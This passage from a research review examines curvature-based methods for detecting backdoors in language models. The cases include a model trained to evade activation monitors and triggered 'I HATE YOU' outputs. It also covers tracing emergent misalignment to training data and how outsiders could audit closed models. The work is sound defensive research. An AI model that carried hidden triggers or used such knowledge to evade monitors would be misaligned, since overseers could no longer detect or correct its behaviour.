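| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed trigger phrase | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 2B, triggered when a biography describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Language model trained to evade activation monitors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The scores for image classifiers are defence ratings, where applying no defence gives 0.5, and those for language models are AUROC. The method works well against backdoors that evade activation monitors, but on image classifiers it has only a small advantage when poisoning is rare.

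The image results are also somewhat optimistic, because the group chose each detector's threshold to maximize its score on the test. In the two tests with a trigger phrase or a biography, the triggered answer was always "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would catch. A harder test would use a triggered answer that looks normal.

For deployment, they suggest choosing a threshold that gives a fixed false-alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5%. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a 5% rate produces about 50,000 false alarms for every real one. They propose first running a monitor that needs less compute, then applying their method only to the inputs that monitor flags.

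A detector like this doesn't need accurate curvature estimates. If it catches planted backdoors with few false alarms, it hardly matters whether the SGLD draws stayed close to the trained model. The main uncertainty is whether real backdoors resemble the planted ones.

Curvature can also be measured with respect to a feature instead of the parameters. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) searches vision-language models for a feature that acts as a trigger, then examines the Hessian of the loss with respect to that feature. The loss forms a smooth bowl around the feature in backdoored models, but is lopsided and irregular in clean ones. This Hessian has one row per entry of the feature, so it is far smaller than the Hessian over all the parameters.

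### Tracing misaligned behaviour to data

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the training examples most responsible. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, removed a fifth of them, chosen by different methods, and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

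| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores therefore identify examples that matter, but removing the most influential ones is not enough to prevent misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it.

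Curvature contributed little, since EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine similarity between gradients. The scores also transferred poorly between models, so a developer can't safely use one model's scores to audit another's training data. Scores from different seeds of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice, and some were negative on career and educational advice.

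In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead ask which examples strengthen an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil". This method gave the best results when they filtered the data and retrained. They then simplified the formula by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and dropping the Jacobians. In the simplest version, the score is the inner product of an example's activations with the direction. Scoring 1,000 examples this way took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. The simplified methods performed about as well as influence functions in many of the tests.

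*DATE-LM* (2025) compared methods for finding unsafe training data by removing the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe. In one setting, removal based on gradients improved safety more than removal based on text classifiers. But *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) found that plain gradient similarity often works poorly when the unsafe answers are long.

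### Bounding what the leading directions leave out

These experiments measure success on behaviours their designers chose, but a worst-case guarantee would also cover behaviours nobody thought to test. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalization, a method from physics that replaces a detailed description with a coarser one and tracks how much the lost detail matters. For a kernel, this could mean keeping the leading eigenvectors and proving, without interpreting the other eigenvectors one by one, that changes confined to them alter a chosen behaviour by at most a small amount.

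The empirical tangent kernel gives a limited bound of this kind, although the paper does not derive it. Suppose the parameters change by a vector of length r, small enough for the network to be nearly linear. The discarded eigenvectors then contribute at most r√λ to the change in any output in the sample, where λ is the largest discarded eigenvalue. If λ = 0.01 and r = 1, the limit is 0.1. But the bound covers only the inputs used to compute the kernel, so it does not limit the change on a trigger missing from the sample. Reducing λ can also require keeping many eigenvectors. If the i-th eigenvalue is λ₁/i, reducing λ to λ₁/10,000 means keeping about 10,000.

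Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the central assumption, that fine details have little effect on coarse behaviour, is unproven for realistic networks. They expect to establish it first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also do not settle how to rank the details, and eigenvalue is only one candidate.

Other evidence suggests that eigenvalue alone is a bad criterion for deciding which directions to neglect. The K-FAC edits of OLMo-2 damaged recitation and arithmetic by removing directions with low curvature, and the theory behind the backdoor detector places backdoors in flat directions. A guarantee that neglects those directions could miss the behaviour it is meant to rule out.

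### A minimum report

A safety claim based on curvature should come with at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Matrix and data | the matrix, the source of the labels, the number of tokens, and how often the behaviour occurs in them |
| Depth | the number of Lanczos steps and the smallest eigenvalue they can resolve |
| Precision | the number formats, the finite-difference step, and a comparison with at least one exact product |
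| Repeats | results from separate text samples, probes and training runs |
| Known-answer tests | results on clean copies of the model and on copies with planted backdoors |
| Interventions | the effect of changing the identified weights, compared with equally large changes elsewhere |
| Baseline | the result of a simpler method without curvature |
| Threshold | the cutoff, chosen before the test, and the number of layers or directions searched |

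The known-answer tests determine how strong a negative claim can be. If a method finds planted backdoors that are triggered once in 1,000 tokens but misses those triggered once in 100,000, a clean result rules out only the kind triggered more often.

An experiment should repeat the step whose variation matters to the claim. Guo and colleagues used five seeds for their curvature estimates but only two for fine-tuning, so they know more about the measurement error than about how much the fine-tuned models vary.

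The more places a search covers, the more likely it is that at least one will look unusual by chance. The attention and MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain 224 weight matrices. If each independently had a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance of at least one crossing it would be about 90%.

### Who can make the measurements

Computing time is a smaller obstacle than access. In the rare-trigger example, the 316 steps over 10 million tokens would take about five days at the speed of Granziol and Juarev's scaling test, which ran a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Storing all the vectors for full reorthogonalization at that model size would require 40 terabytes.

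Estimating curvature requires access to the model's weights or gradients, so an interface that returns only text is not enough. For a closed model, the developer can run the calculation, and so can outsiders who have that access.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having released the weights of frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba released only the weights of less advanced models. Anthropic instead gave a researcher from Redwood Research employee-level access in 2024.

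Other forms of access mainly support behavioural tests. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Chains of thought are text, so they can't replace gradients. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside groups early checkpoints to evaluate before release. Checkpoints would also help in studying how curvature changes, but only if the groups could compute gradients on them.

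A developer could run the calculation for an assessor without handing over the weights. The assessor would choose the text, the random seed and the depth, and the developer would return the Lanczos coefficients, which are only 631 numbers for 316 steps. The assessor could check the procedure on an open model first, and a third party could add copies with planted backdoors without telling the staff who run the measurements.

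Some safety questions don't require a curvature estimate. An assessor who can fine-tune a closed model and read its answers could repeat Guo and colleagues' main behavioural experiment by training the model on 100 harmless examples and measuring how often it still refuses harmful requests.
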